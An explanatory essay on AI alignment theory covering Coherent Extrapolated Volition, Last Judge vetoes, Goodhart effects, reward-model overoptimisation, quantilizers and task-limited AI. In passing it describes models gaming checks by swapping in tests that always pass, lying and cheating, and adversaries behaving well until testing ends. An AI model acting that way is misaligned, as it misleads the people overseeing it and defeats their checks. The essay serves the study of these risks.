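It can also be unclear which outcomes count as leaving things alone. Yudkowsky regards ageing as one of the background rules of our present world, and the opposite of what he would prefer. Someone might describe ending ageing as preventing deaths, which sounds like "stop", or as transforming human life, which sounds like "do this". The cautious rule is also most attractive when the present is tolerable. Under that rule, if our distant selves were right about something wonderful that we cannot understand, we would go without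 it.

He adds a stricter precaution for a young AI. If spread and muddle together become too great, the AI must not guess but should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down. That way, if humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt fails visibly and harmlessly.

### The initial dynamic

The programmers do not have to get all of this right, because the machine can revise it according to what people's extrapolated selves would want. Yudkowsky calls the programmers' procedure the "initial dynamic". Its main purpose is to answer a question about its replacement, such as "What dynamic for extrapolating a volition would we want?" A more general request would be to write whatever code humanity wants to run. The result could be a better version of CEV, a constitution, or something that is not an AI at all.

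The first version still has to be good enough to answer extremely complex questions. Two satisfactory versions might also improve themselves into different final ones, each the best by its own standard. This did not worry Yudkowsky much, so long as people ended up somewhere good to live, but it may matter more to someone who hoped that CEV would find the one right answer to moral questions.

In a message to a mailing list later that spring, *Re: Collective Volition* (2004), he explained why the machine should work out what extrapolated humanity would decide, which is a broader question than what humanity would want. A machine with the fixed goal of satisfying people's utility functions might alter people to make them easier to satisfy. People also have to make some choices that come before any utility function, such as whether to seek the best outcome or accept one that is good enough. The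 machine should therefore treat its own decisions, including those about its own code, as an approximation of what extrapolated humanity would decide.

CEV could also be a lasting arrangement for running the world, which Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live". He imagined that extrapolated humanity would choose universal background rules rather than optimise every detail of people's lives. These rules would resemble laws of nature more than legislation and be few enough for everyone to learn. He did not want the programmers to put such features into the initial dynamic, because they are complicated guesses about what people would choose and may be hard to remove later.

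Two days after he finished the text, Yudkowsky decided that he had mixed up these two purposes, and he inserted a passage declaring the essay obsolete. The problem was in his rules about coherence and influence. He was happy for people to have to compromise over ordinary rules. But if the initial dynamic also required compromise over how to change the rules, people could remove that requirement only by compromising, and the programmers' first attempt might last far too long. He now thought that a sufficiently strong win might need to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely.

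The cautious treatment of "do this" is one of the more reassuring parts of the proposal, but it may not apply when the machine chooses its own successor. Yudkowsky moved those rules to the Nice Place to Live, and would allow them into the initial dynamic only if they did not make the dynamic too hard to improve. This is a real drawback, because choosing a successor is the most consequential decision the machine will make, and a rule that lets people easily correct a bad procedure will also let them discard a good one.

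Yudkowsky gave up the essay's mixture of purposes but kept CEV as an initial dynamic, though he did remark that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. An entry on the old wiki of the online forum LessWrong is therefore misleading when it states that he considered CEV obsolete almost immediately after publication. The Arbital restatement, which he helped to write and which LessWrong last updated in August 2023, still defends CEV.

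### Checking the answer

An initial dynamic might work exactly as its programmers designed it and still harm people. The obvious precaution is to look at the future it proposes before letting the machine act.

Yudkowsky worries about how people who look at the result will react. He imagines showing Americans of 1800 the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that the federal government had forced every state to treat black people as equals. Many abolitionists would welcome the end of slavery but recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. He thinks something about our own future is guaranteed to horrify us too, however good that future is, because moral progress will continue. Programmers who looked at the result would therefore be tempted to override it, like the Greeks who saw no glorious deaths ahead, but without looking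 they could miss a disaster.

His proposed compromise is a Last Judge, someone known for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the outcome and returns a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. The programmers may refuse to run a future they cannot accept, but they may not adjust it.

A team that can repeatedly reject a result and try again can use its veto to steer the outcome. If it tries *n* different procedures and keeps the result it likes best, it has made a choice worth log₂ *n* bits. Yudkowsky would allow three attempts, or about 1.6 bits, and regards a team that needs sixteen, or 4 bits, as incompetent. Arbital adds that a long series of attempts is suspect because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden, and it might well have as many flaws as the others.

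Arbital also describes how to keep the judge from passing on anything more than the verdict. The judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the verdict is 0, so that the programmers learn only that the judge rejected the future. Looking at a simulated future could be dangerous, because it might contain things that would manipulate anyone who saw them.

These arrangements limit what the judge can tell the programmers, but they do not make the judge wiser. Yudkowsky gives a hard case, in which a machine follows the wishes of each infant separately. It might find that infants do not want to become adults, and develop them into powerful minds of some other kind. A Last Judge would see weeping parents, alongside sophisticated philosophical arguments that all was well. Yudkowsky would want to stop this, but he admits that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten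 right.

A Last Judge's single-bit verdict, accept or reject, is also of little use when several futures seem equally legitimate, because the judge cannot say that a different one would be better. In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, a message on the mailing list where Yudkowsky discussed his proposal, a critic asks what should happen if people's extrapolated volitions could settle at any of several endpoints. The machine could choose the endpoint that most people would reach, averaged over all plausible environments. The critic is uncomfortable letting that average determine the next phase of the universe, and asks whether a Last Judge would stop the process.

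One might give the off switch to an extrapolated version of the judge, who would understand the proposed future much better. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post on LessWrong, lists several ways this could fail. The switch might not work when it is needed. Reckless people who felt sure of their goal might remove it, and sensible people might disable it if it kept stopping their AI, they suspected a fault, and a rival team was about to launch something worse.

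In the post's most interesting case, the switch works but nobody uses it. Suppose the designers misunderstand what a human mind is, so that extrapolating the judge produces a different sort of being. This being knows it is not human and feels uneasy about vetoing a human project, so it approves a future it can see is terrible. The real judge shares the designers' misunderstanding and does not object either. The being's scruples are rather contrived, but the difficulty is real. If the same mistaken theory of extrapolation produces both the goal and the judge of the goal, the judge may be unable or unwilling to correct the mistake. A living judge avoids this problem but could be horrified by the future, like the Americans of 1800.

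Arbital describes a more elaborate check in case 90% of people turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. Such people might want a world in which they have rights but are allowed to create artificial people and hurt them. The machine would first extrapolate everyone, then separately extrapolate the people who had contributed to the project, who could only vote for or against the first result. If they rejected it, the machine would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any parts of people's decision-making that would disregard others if given unchecked power. If the contributors rejected this second result too, the machine would shut down.

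No living person sees the future under this arrangement, which removes much of the temptation to meddle. The contributors also have little influence, because they can bring about only three outcomes. This is 1.6 bits, the same amount Yudkowsky would give a team with three attempts. But they still have a privilege that nobody else has, and any fault in the extrapolation method would also affect their extrapolated selves.

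### How the later version differs

Arbital's definition keeps the structure of the 2004 one but asks for more thorough improvements.

| | Yudkowsky's 2004 paper | Arbital's restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | We knew more | We knew everything the AI knew |
| Thought | We thought faster, and more cleverly | We thought as fast as the AI and could consider all the arguments |
| Character | We were more the people we wished we were | We knew ourselves perfectly and had better self-control or ability to change ourselves |
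| Company | We had grown up farther together | No separate condition |
| Agreement | Strong, clear agreement without strong opposition | Whatever most existing humans would predictably want |
| How far to go | Probably "emergency first aid" | The ideal thing to do with an autonomous superintelligence |

A person who knew everything a superintelligence knew, and had considered every argument, would presumably hold many opinions that we could not follow. By the 2004 paper's standards, most of these would be long-distance volitions, which the machine should hesitate to act on except as warnings. Arbital's definition does not similarly discount distant volitions, which makes it simpler but gives people less protection from ideal selves they would not recognise.

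Both versions probably still contain undefined words that make a goal hard to program. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, accepted that Yudkowsky had stopped relying on undefined terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", which his earlier guidelines had used, but thought the new theory introduced problems of its own. According to Arbital, even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden.

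### First aid or the best possible future

People often use CEV as a name for making the whole reachable future as good as possible. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, a "CEV-style Sovereign" is a machine that wants exactly what our extrapolated selves want. It would therefore be safe to let it "optimize all the future galaxies" without allowing people to stop it, although the essay dismisses CEV as a first attempt. (A Sovereign is an autonomous AI, one that pursues an open-ended goal on its own judgement.)

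The 2004 paper suggests a much more modest role for CEV than optimising the whole future. Yudkowsky asks whether CEV should maximise or satisfice (choose an outcome that is good enough), and guesses that people would want it to satisfice. It would apply "emergency first aid to human civilization" and give people time to grow up, without doing humanity's work or deciding its future. People could take over by voting directly once their decisions had caught up with their volitions.

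The choice matters most when the machine cannot predict how humanity would develop. Suppose that humanity could develop in three equally likely ways, that each would lead people to score two plans differently, and that any score of 60 or more is good enough.

| | First humanity | Second humanity | Third humanity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 100 | 100 | 10 | 70 |
| Plan Y | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

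A machine that maximised the average would choose X and accept a one-in-three chance of a future that people would hate. A machine designed to find an outcome acceptable to all three humanities would choose Y. Y is considerably worse than X if people turn out to be like the first or second humanity, and someone who cares only about the expected total has no reason to accept that loss.

Satisficing also needs less detailed predictions. Yudkowsky imagines an approximate extrapolation that gives 99% confidence that 78% to 82% of people would agree with some proposal. That might be enough to justify emergency measures, or even to write the machine's successor, although it would not show what any particular person would want.

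Arbital describes CEV as the "literally optimal or ideal or normative" thing to do with an autonomous superintelligence, provided that its designers can align it perfectly with a very complicated target. This is a claim about which instruction would be best to give the machine. It need not mean a return to maximising, because the best instruction might lead the machine to do very little.

Whether CEV would maximise value throughout our future light cone therefore depends on what people's extrapolated selves would decide. They would have to agree about what is valuable, want as much of it as possible, even in galaxies that nobody has visited, and want the machine to bring this about. Yudkowsky hoped for octillions of lives, with stars and galaxies as our cities, and people who knew more might be persuaded that leaving so many stars unused was a terrible waste. But the definition of CEV does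 not guarantee that they would reach this conclusion.

If the machine predicted that extrapolated humanity would strongly agree to fill a lifeless galaxy of ten billion stars with as many happy people as possible, it would set about doing so. If it predicted that some people would want cities there and others wilderness, there might be too little coherence to act on either wish, in which case the machine should keep the question open.

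Keeping it open could take a great deal of power. Like the narrow learner described earlier, the machine might have to send a fleet to secure the galaxy before the expansion of space put the galaxy out of reach. Even a machine that offered only first aid might therefore have to act across much of the region that a maximiser would want to use.

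## Why errors in the goal cost more as optimisation gets stronger

Designers who set a machine to work on billions of galaxies would almost certainly give it a goal slightly different from the one they meant. We tolerate such differences all the time. A school that judges its teachers by exam marks will see some cramming, but most of its pupils still learn to read. Yudkowsky and others expect a similar error to do far more harm in a superintelligence, because it would pursue its goal much harder than any school pursues marks.

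1. Human value has many parts.
2. Any goal that people program into a machine will omit or distort some of those parts.
3. A machine that optimises strongly will sacrifice whatever its goal omits.
4. So a future shaped by such a machine will lack most of what people value.

Few people dispute that human value has many parts. The claim that errors in the goal do more damage as optimisation gets stronger is more doubtful, and it is the one we can test mathematically.

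### Losing a single value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human morals reliably and in detail. He imagines three machines, each with nearly all our values but missing one.

One of them lacks boredom. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time, out to the farthest reaches of its light cone. Another values the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend, and has done neither. The last has every human value except a concern for conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but there is nobody to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether such a machine is possible.)

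He claims that more than one value is this important, but not that every value is. *In Praise of Boredom*, another of his essays, says that losing any one of sympathy, boredom and consciousness would mean losing most of the future's expected value. He adds that if an alien species had evolved just these few things, we might want to be friends with it. This is encouraging, since it suggests that a goal could omit a great deal and still lead to a future we would like.

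Value could also be complicated without being fragile. In the 2004 paper's illustration, human values are a sum of 245 parts. If the parts were equally important, a machine that reduced one of them to zero and left the others alone would lose less than half a percent of the total. Boredom seems to behave more like a factor in a product,

*U = U₁ × U₂ × … × U₂₄₅*,

where a single zero makes the whole thing zero. Yudkowsky does not argue for a product over a sum. He relies on our reaction to the examples, and says that a full defence would take up most of what he had written on his blog. The examples of boredom and consciousness are persuasive, but they don't tell us how many other values are like them.

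Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not see endless repetition as pointless, because it would judge repetition by its own goal, which doesn't penalise it. He also doesn't think that every intelligent mind needs boredom. A mind has good reason to explore until it finds something that works well, but after that most goals are best served by repeating it. Humans want novelty for its own sake, which he regards as an accident of how we evolved.

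He also denies being parochial. He would be delighted by a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he could not understand. But he thinks that wanting such a future is itself a human value, and that a machine without that value would have no reason to bring one about.

In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky blamed omissions in programmed goals on a habit of imagining the machine as an attentive human student. Ten commandments make sense to a student who already has the emotions behind them, but a machine would receive only the ten statements.

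Modern systems learn from examples instead, which convey much more than ten statements could. But Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that a trained system inevitably falls short of its objective, because it cannot represent every possible solution, it learns from a limited sample of the world, and its training stops before finding the best solution. For example, a program that has learned to recognise insects from photographs may fail when there are no leaves in the background. The objective is also only an approximation of what the developers wanted.

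All this is true of every useful trained program, so it is not enough to show that strong optimisation ends badly. Whether it does depends on the kind of error in the goal.

### When the score is slightly wrong

People who worry about imperfect goals often cite Goodhart's law, which in the simplest case is milder than Marilyn Strathern's wording suggests: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

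Suppose an AI chooses among *n* plans. Each plan has a true value *V* and an error *X*, both drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The AI sees only the proxy score *U = V + X* and picks the plan with the highest *U*.

Since *V* and *X* vary equally, we should expect half of any high score to be value and half to be error. Let *mₙ* be the average of the highest of *n* draws from the bell curve that *V* and *X* each follow. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages √2 × *mₙ*. The true value of the plan with that score averages half as much, or *mₙ*/√2. An AI with a perfect goal would average *mₙ*.

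| Plans compared | Value with the flawed score | Value with a perfect goal | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 4.86 | 1.42 |

The shortfall caused by the error does grow as the search widens, roughly tripling from the top row to the bottom. But the value people actually get also rises, and is always about 71% of what a perfect goal would have achieved. If the errors were three times as large, the share would be 32%, but searching more plans would still increase the value people get. Someone who believes that strong optimisation destroys value therefore has to explain why the real situation is worse than this one.

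*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways in which a proxy can fail, all of which exam marks can illustrate. The "regressional" kind is the one in the table. Pupils with the very highest marks are usually lucky as well as good, so their marks overstate how good they are. In the "causal" kind, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the real aim, as when a teacher hands out the answers. In the "extremal" kind, the link between the proxy and the aim holds over the ordinary range but breaks outside it. A pupil who practises past papers for an hour a week probably learns something, but one who does it for sixteen hours a day may learn nothing else. In the "adversarial" kind, another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends, as when a pupil steals the exam paper.

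These failures appear in roughly that order as optimisation gets more powerful. Adversarial failures are especially hard to observe in advance, because an adversary has reason to behave well until testing is over. Every test a project runs could therefore reveal only mild regressional failures.

### When a few errors are enormous

If errors follow a bell curve, extreme ones are almost impossible. An error of 20 standard deviations or more has a probability of less than one in 10⁸⁸, so a plan that scores very highly probably has some real merit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that a very high score can stop being evidence of merit if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as the error gets larger. Some people are a thousand times as rich as the average person but nobody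 is a thousand times as tall, because wealth has a heavy tail and height has a light one.

Suppose value still follows a bell curve, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number *x* with probability 1/*x*³. One plan in 8,000 then has an error above 20. If the AI finds a plan that scores over 20, that plan is almost certainly one of these, and its score is very weak evidence of its value.

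The next table shows the average true value of all plans that reach a given score. Plans picked at random have an average true value of 0.

| Minimum score | Value if errors follow the bell curve | Value if errors have a heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With the heavy tail, a moderately demanding AI does people some good and an extremely demanding one does almost none. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average value falls back to that of a random plan as the required score rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The name is a little strong, because they prove only that the benefit of optimising vanishes, and whether that is a catastrophe depends on what a random plan would do. A random essay does little harm, but a random arrangement of a galaxy's matter would probably have nobody alive in it.

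The theorem requires the error to be independent of the value, and value to have a much lighter tail than error. People who think the best futures are astronomically better than ordinary good ones might reject the second condition. If value had the same heavy tail as the error, an enormous score would be as likely to come from a wonderful plan as from a large error, and searching for plans with enormous scores would still lead to better outcomes on average.

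### What the goal leaves out

In both of these cases the score contains random error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies goals that leave out something people care about, which is closer to Yudkowsky's argument. In its model, people value several goods, limited resources force a choice between them, and the machine's goal includes only some of them.

Suppose a country has 100 units of land, of which *f* are farmland and *w* are forest. The machine's goal counts only food, so it keeps clearing forest. The harm depends on how much people need the forest. If they love forests but can live without them, the value of the outcome might be √*f* + √*w*. If the forests supply all the drinking water, it might be ln *f* + ln *w*, which falls without limit as the forest disappears.

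| Farmland | Forest | People can live without forest | People cannot live without forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | below any number |

At first the machine makes things better in both countries because they had too little farmland. It continues past the best point, 50, because its goal includes no reason to stop. The people who need the water die, and those who only love forests end up about a fifth worse off than when they started.

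Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for any chosen level of value, however low, a machine that pursues an incomplete goal to the limit will end up below that level if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. This is true, for example, if each good contributes separately to value and to the resources used, and each extra unit of a good adds less value for the resources it takes. Second, some good missing from the goal must be able to fall far enough to bring value below the chosen level before that good reaches its minimum. A country that can live without forests fails the second condition, because its forest reaches zero while life is still tolerable.

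The result holds whichever goods the designers include and however the machine searches. In the paper's example, a website's owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these they put into the goal, the total value eventually falls below where it started.

This supports the premise that strong optimisation sacrifices what a goal omits, but it does not cover every goal that merely distorts something. In the country that needs its forests for water, suppose the goal includes forests at half their proper weight, so that the machine maximises 2 ln *f* + ln *w*. It will leave a third of the land as forest, and people will end up with 7.7 instead of the best possible 7.8, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

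Distorting a value can be as bad as omitting it. If the goal counts each unit of farmland as worth 1 and each unit of forest as worth 0.99, however much of either already exists, the machine will clear every forest for farmland. The weights are almost equal, but the designers left out that each unit of forest matters more as less forest remains. So we can't judge how dangerous a goal is by how small its errors look.

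Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider some remedies. If the machine keeps everything its goal leaves out exactly as it was, any improvement by the goal's standard is a real improvement. But the machine would have to protect a long list of things that nobody had managed to write down. People could instead give it a goal that covers what they currently care about most, and revise the goal before the trade-offs turn bad. This works if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A machine that might waste resources could destroy any amount of forest for a trivial gain in food, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. People also have to remain able to change the goal, which might be possible with a machine that has limited tasks but might not be with an autonomous one that has a permanent goal.

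### Optimising less

If the trouble comes from optimising a flawed goal too strongly, designers could build a machine that optimises less strongly. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a "quantilizer" meant to do this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market. If the AI simply maximises profit, it will not take into account whether it causes a crash.

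A quantilizer starts from a collection of plans that people consider fairly safe, such as those human traders might follow. It ranks them by expected profit, keeps the top fraction *q* (for example, the top 1%), and picks one of those at random.

Cutting the collection down to a fraction *q* makes each remaining plan 1/*q* times as likely as before, and no plan gains more than that. So if a plan picked from the whole collection would do harm *C* on average, then

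average harm from the quantilizer ≤ *C*/*q*.

Suppose one in every 10,000 traders' plans would crash the market. With *q* at 1%, the quantilizer has at most a 1% chance of causing a crash, even if all the plans that cause crashes are among the most profitable. A maximiser would certainly cause a crash if the most profitable plan were one of these. The quantilizer's guarantee also doesn't depend on knowing what makes plans dangerous, which the designers of a flawed goal don't know.

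In the heavy-tailed example, the best point to stop optimising comes early. About a tenth of all plans score at least 3, and their average value is 1.3. About one in a thousand scores at least 10, and the average value of these plans is only 0.3. A quantilizer that chose from the top tenth would do about four times as well on average as one that chose from the top thousandth.

We know where to stop in that example because we invented the errors. In practice, as *Embedded Agency* points out, somebody has to estimate the expected error and choose an acceptable risk. Maier and colleagues think that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a firm limit on how far developers optimise it. They also think that the worst case, where further optimisation harms what people want, is plausibly the default. The table of minimum scores somewhat supports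 their view about the breaking point. At a minimum score of 3, plans have a fairly high average value with either kind of error, so someone who had tested only up to that point might not suspect that the two cases were about to diverge. But not knowing which kind of error a goal contains is a reason for caution, and does not make the worst kind more likely.

A quantilizer has other limits. If each decision carries a 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a hundred independent decisions is 63%. A quantilizer also depends on the collection of plans it starts with. Choosing from the top 1% amounts to about 6.6 bits of selection, so it cannot find plans that ordinary planners would almost never come up with. There are plenty of human trading strategies to choose from, but nobody has a collection of safe, well-understood plans for ten billion stars. A commenter in Forethought's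 newsletter also considers how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

### Experiments with reward models

Developers of language models already try to limit how far they optimise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they will prefer. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Since the scores are only a proxy for good answers, most developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

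*D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))*,

where *P(x)* and *Q(x)* are the probabilities that the new and the original model give to an answer *x*.

According to Kwa and colleagues, Gao and colleagues (2023) named what goes wrong without enough of this restraint "overoptimisation". If the divergence grows too large, the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse by the true standard. The value that people get therefore rises and then falls, as in the forest example.

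The penalty is a weaker safeguard than it looks if errors have a heavy tail. Take the errors from the earlier example, and suppose that the model gives an answer with an error above a million once in every 10,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before. This raises its average score by at least 100 without improving its answers. The divergence is only about 0.003, compared with about 0.19 for writing two answers each time and keeping the better one, so the penalty is very small. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed scores, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence.

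They then checked whether a small and a medium-sized reward model have heavy-tailed scores. They fed both models 30,000 random strings of word fragments, and also gave the medium one 16,000 passages written by a chatbot. The scores mostly followed something like a bell curve, though the medium model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the medium model would wrongly score very highly. If the chatbot gave the best of these as one in every hundred answers, its divergence would be an enormous 13.35, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03.

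The light-tailed scores of those reward models suggest, but don't prove, that their errors are light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are light-tailed and independent of value, relaxing the penalty makes the true value rise without limit. In Gao's results, the true value falls, so at least one of these assumptions must sometimes be wrong. Kwa and colleagues think independence does not hold in practice. For instance, a reward model that slightly prefers long answers makes larger errors on the answers that waste the reader's time.

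Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that if developers push very hard on a reward model's score, the language model may start printing the same word over and over, because the reward model happens to score it highly. In language models that owe most of their abilities to imitating human writing, he accepts that this is harmless, since the model becomes useless and the developers can turn the penalty back up. But he expects future systems to get their abilities from reinforcement learning itself, so pushing harder on the score would make them more capable as well as stranger.

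Byrnes saw signs of the change in how companies were training models in 2025. By then they were also rewarding models for completing tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. A model can earn that reward by replacing the tests with ones that always pass. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted to using training tasks that models could complete by cheating, and Byrnes mentions heavy users who found that newer models lied and cheated more than earlier ones. Users' impressions are weak evidence, and developers can repair a faulty test once they find it. But a system that cheats because cheating works is a more worrying failure than one that prints the same word over and over.

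### How narrow is the target?

Even if most errors in a goal would be ruinous, designers may still be unlikely to make one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value we could achieve, but points out that people often hit narrow targets. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them.

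The comparison is fair, but the engineers could crash an aeroplane and build another, while someone who gives a permanent goal to a machine that nobody can stop may not get a second attempt. A procedure that can correct itself, such as CEV's initial dynamic, should be easier to get right than a complete and accurate list of human values, but a serious mistake in the procedure might also spoil its corrections.

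Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky that a superintelligence would probably be badly misaligned, but he thinks the target is wider than Yudkowsky does. He reads Yudkowsky as picturing either a machine with a specific limited task or one that permanently decides the fate of the accessible universe by its own preferences, which would then have to be exactly right. Byrnes thinks a machine could also want to set up a long period of human reflection and follow the result, or to gain power and hand it over to some person or institution. Such a machine could bring about a permanent dictatorship, but perhaps not extinction, and its designers would not have to specify what a good future contains.

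Byrnes's proposal relies on the machine caring about how things happen as well as how they turn out. If it cares only that people have power in the end, its best plan might be to lock them up somewhere safe, take control of everything, and hand that control to them later. If it wants people to keep power throughout, it has a reason to let them correct it. Byrnes also objects to treating "optimisation pressure" as an outside force acting on the machine. On his view, a superintelligence will optimise something ruthlessly if it wants to, and otherwise it won't, just as someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend doesn't go looking for loopholes in friendship.

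A reader replied in the comments that such wishes may not last. A machine that wants more human lives will build successors that want the same, but a machine that merely objects to committing murder itself has no obvious reason to pass on its objection. The reader compared this to someone who is disgusted by picking up insects but can still hire somebody else to do it. Byrnes answered that wanting people to keep power continuously is a wish about the world, regardless of who acts, so a successor could inherit it. That seems right for this wish, but the designers still have to define what counts as keeping power.

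The harm done by a wrong goal also depends on how quickly extra resources lose value to the machine. Suppose its goal gives 99% of the weight to something we find worthless and 1% to human flourishing. If extra resources always have the same value to it, it will put everything into whichever use gives the better return, and we may get nothing. If each extra galaxy put to a given use adds less value than the last, as with the logarithms in the forest example, it will leave us 1% of its resources. On Ord's estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies, that is 200 million galaxies. Most people would be content with that, but someone who thinks value grows in proportion to the number of happy lives would say we had lost 99% of the possible value.

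Byrnes doubts that such percentages mean much. He regards the "goodness of the future" as something of an incoherent mess, with no well-defined scale for measuring it. If he is right, we cannot say exactly how much worse a given error in the goal would make the future, though we could still say that a galaxy of paperclips is worse than one with people in it.

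## Why a limited task is thought easier than an open-ended mission

A machine with a flawed goal will ruin a distant galaxy only if the goal gives it a reason to go there. Designers could therefore give the first very powerful AI a small job with a definite end and leave the question of what the whole future should contain for later. Yudkowsky now recommends something like this himself, although he expects even the small job to go wrong.

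### Task AI and autonomous AI

A task AI carries out orders that people give it one after another, each limited in scope. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an order is limited if the machine can complete it with a bounded amount of effort, and if further effort would not improve the result by the machine's own standard. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.)

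A task AI, in Arbital's sense, has to stop once its task is done, and a limited order does not guarantee that it will. Suppose a machine is told to paint one car pink and wants to be as certain as possible that it has succeeded. After painting the car it has a 1% doubt, and every further inspection halves the doubt. Ten inspections reduce it to about one in 100,000, but it never reaches zero, so the machine always has a reason to build another sensor or to guard the car against anyone who might repaint it. A machine that received the same order but was content with 99% certainty would stop once it had painted the car, and only this second machine is a task AI.

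An autonomous AI, by contrast, has an open-ended goal. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* describes it as a machine that should neither need nor accept further direction, and as the hardest kind of friendly AI to build. A machine running CEV would be autonomous even if it decided to do very little, because it would have made that decision itself.

Some task AIs would have limited knowledge as well as limited jobs. A "behaviourist genie" might understand matter well enough to invent new technology, but its designers would forbid it to model human minds in any detail. This should make it harder for the AI to trick its operators, since tricking people generally requires predicting them.

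### Two strawberries on a plate

Yudkowsky has long illustrated the problem with an imaginary task in which an AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular level but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), explains what each part of the task tests. Nobody today can copy a strawberry cell by cell, so a machine that could do it would have to be extremely capable. If it makes strawberries and not something else, its designers have managed to direct it. If it then stops, either it is corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down, or it understands very well what people mean by doing nothing.

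"Nothing else" cannot be quite literal, because the machine has to get its atoms from somewhere. We could imagine giving it a football stadium full of supplies and asking it to have no significant effect outside it. The job is useless, but convenient for comparing a task AI with a machine that runs CEV.

The designers have much less to specify for the strawberry task. They have to convey what a strawberry is, when two cells count as the same, and which side effects to avoid, but they don't have to specify whether a large happy population is better than a small one. *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics*, a forum post that defends Yudkowsky's approach, argues that if the developers of a strawberry machine need a full understanding of metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean) to make it safe, they have made a catastrophic mistake and should start again.

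The weak point of a limited task is its side effects. If the designers tell the machine to avoid harm, they need to define harm, which means specifying much of what humans value. Supporters of task AI hope to avoid this by having the machine affect as little as possible beyond the job and report any large effects it expects, so that people can judge them. The designers would then need to define "large effect" but not "good". Even so, a crude version could go badly wrong, because a machine that tried as hard as possible to minimise its impact might reorganise the whole universe to do so.

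Either machine would also have to act in situations unlike any in its training. Developers can train an AI safely only where its mistakes do little damage. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky points out that nobody could let an AI learn from a million failed attempts at inventing nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules). The AI would have to apply what it had learned on easier problems, and its good behaviour would have to carry over too. The strawberry machine would face unfamiliar problems in biology and engineering, and a machine running CEV would also face them in ethics, because it would have to predict what people would think after improvements that nobody has undergone.

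This difference is larger than it may seem, because physical results reveal some mistakes and not others. A machine with a wrong theory of strawberry cells will produce mush and can then revise the theory. Yudkowsky thinks nothing similar corrects a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. A machine that wrongly predicted that extrapolated humanity would want more monuments could build them without any physical result revealing the mistake.

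People can check the strawberries by slicing them and looking at the cells under a microscope. It is much harder to check the plan for making them, or to be sure that the machine has done nothing else. Yudkowsky compares us to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the complete design of an air conditioner but can't understand why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physics they don't know. He argues that if people can foresee everything a plan will do, the machine that produced it is weaker than they are in that field. With CEV, people would have trouble checking the result as well as the plan, since they could misjudge a proposed future as easily as a Last Judge could.

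A task AI should also be easier to correct. It can ask its user questions before and during a job, and the user can change its design before giving it the next job. An autonomous AI would have to find its own mistakes. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* adds that asking depends on somebody noticing that an order is ambiguous, which is not guaranteed. An AI asked for strawberries has no reason to check if it is quite sure that plastic ones will do.

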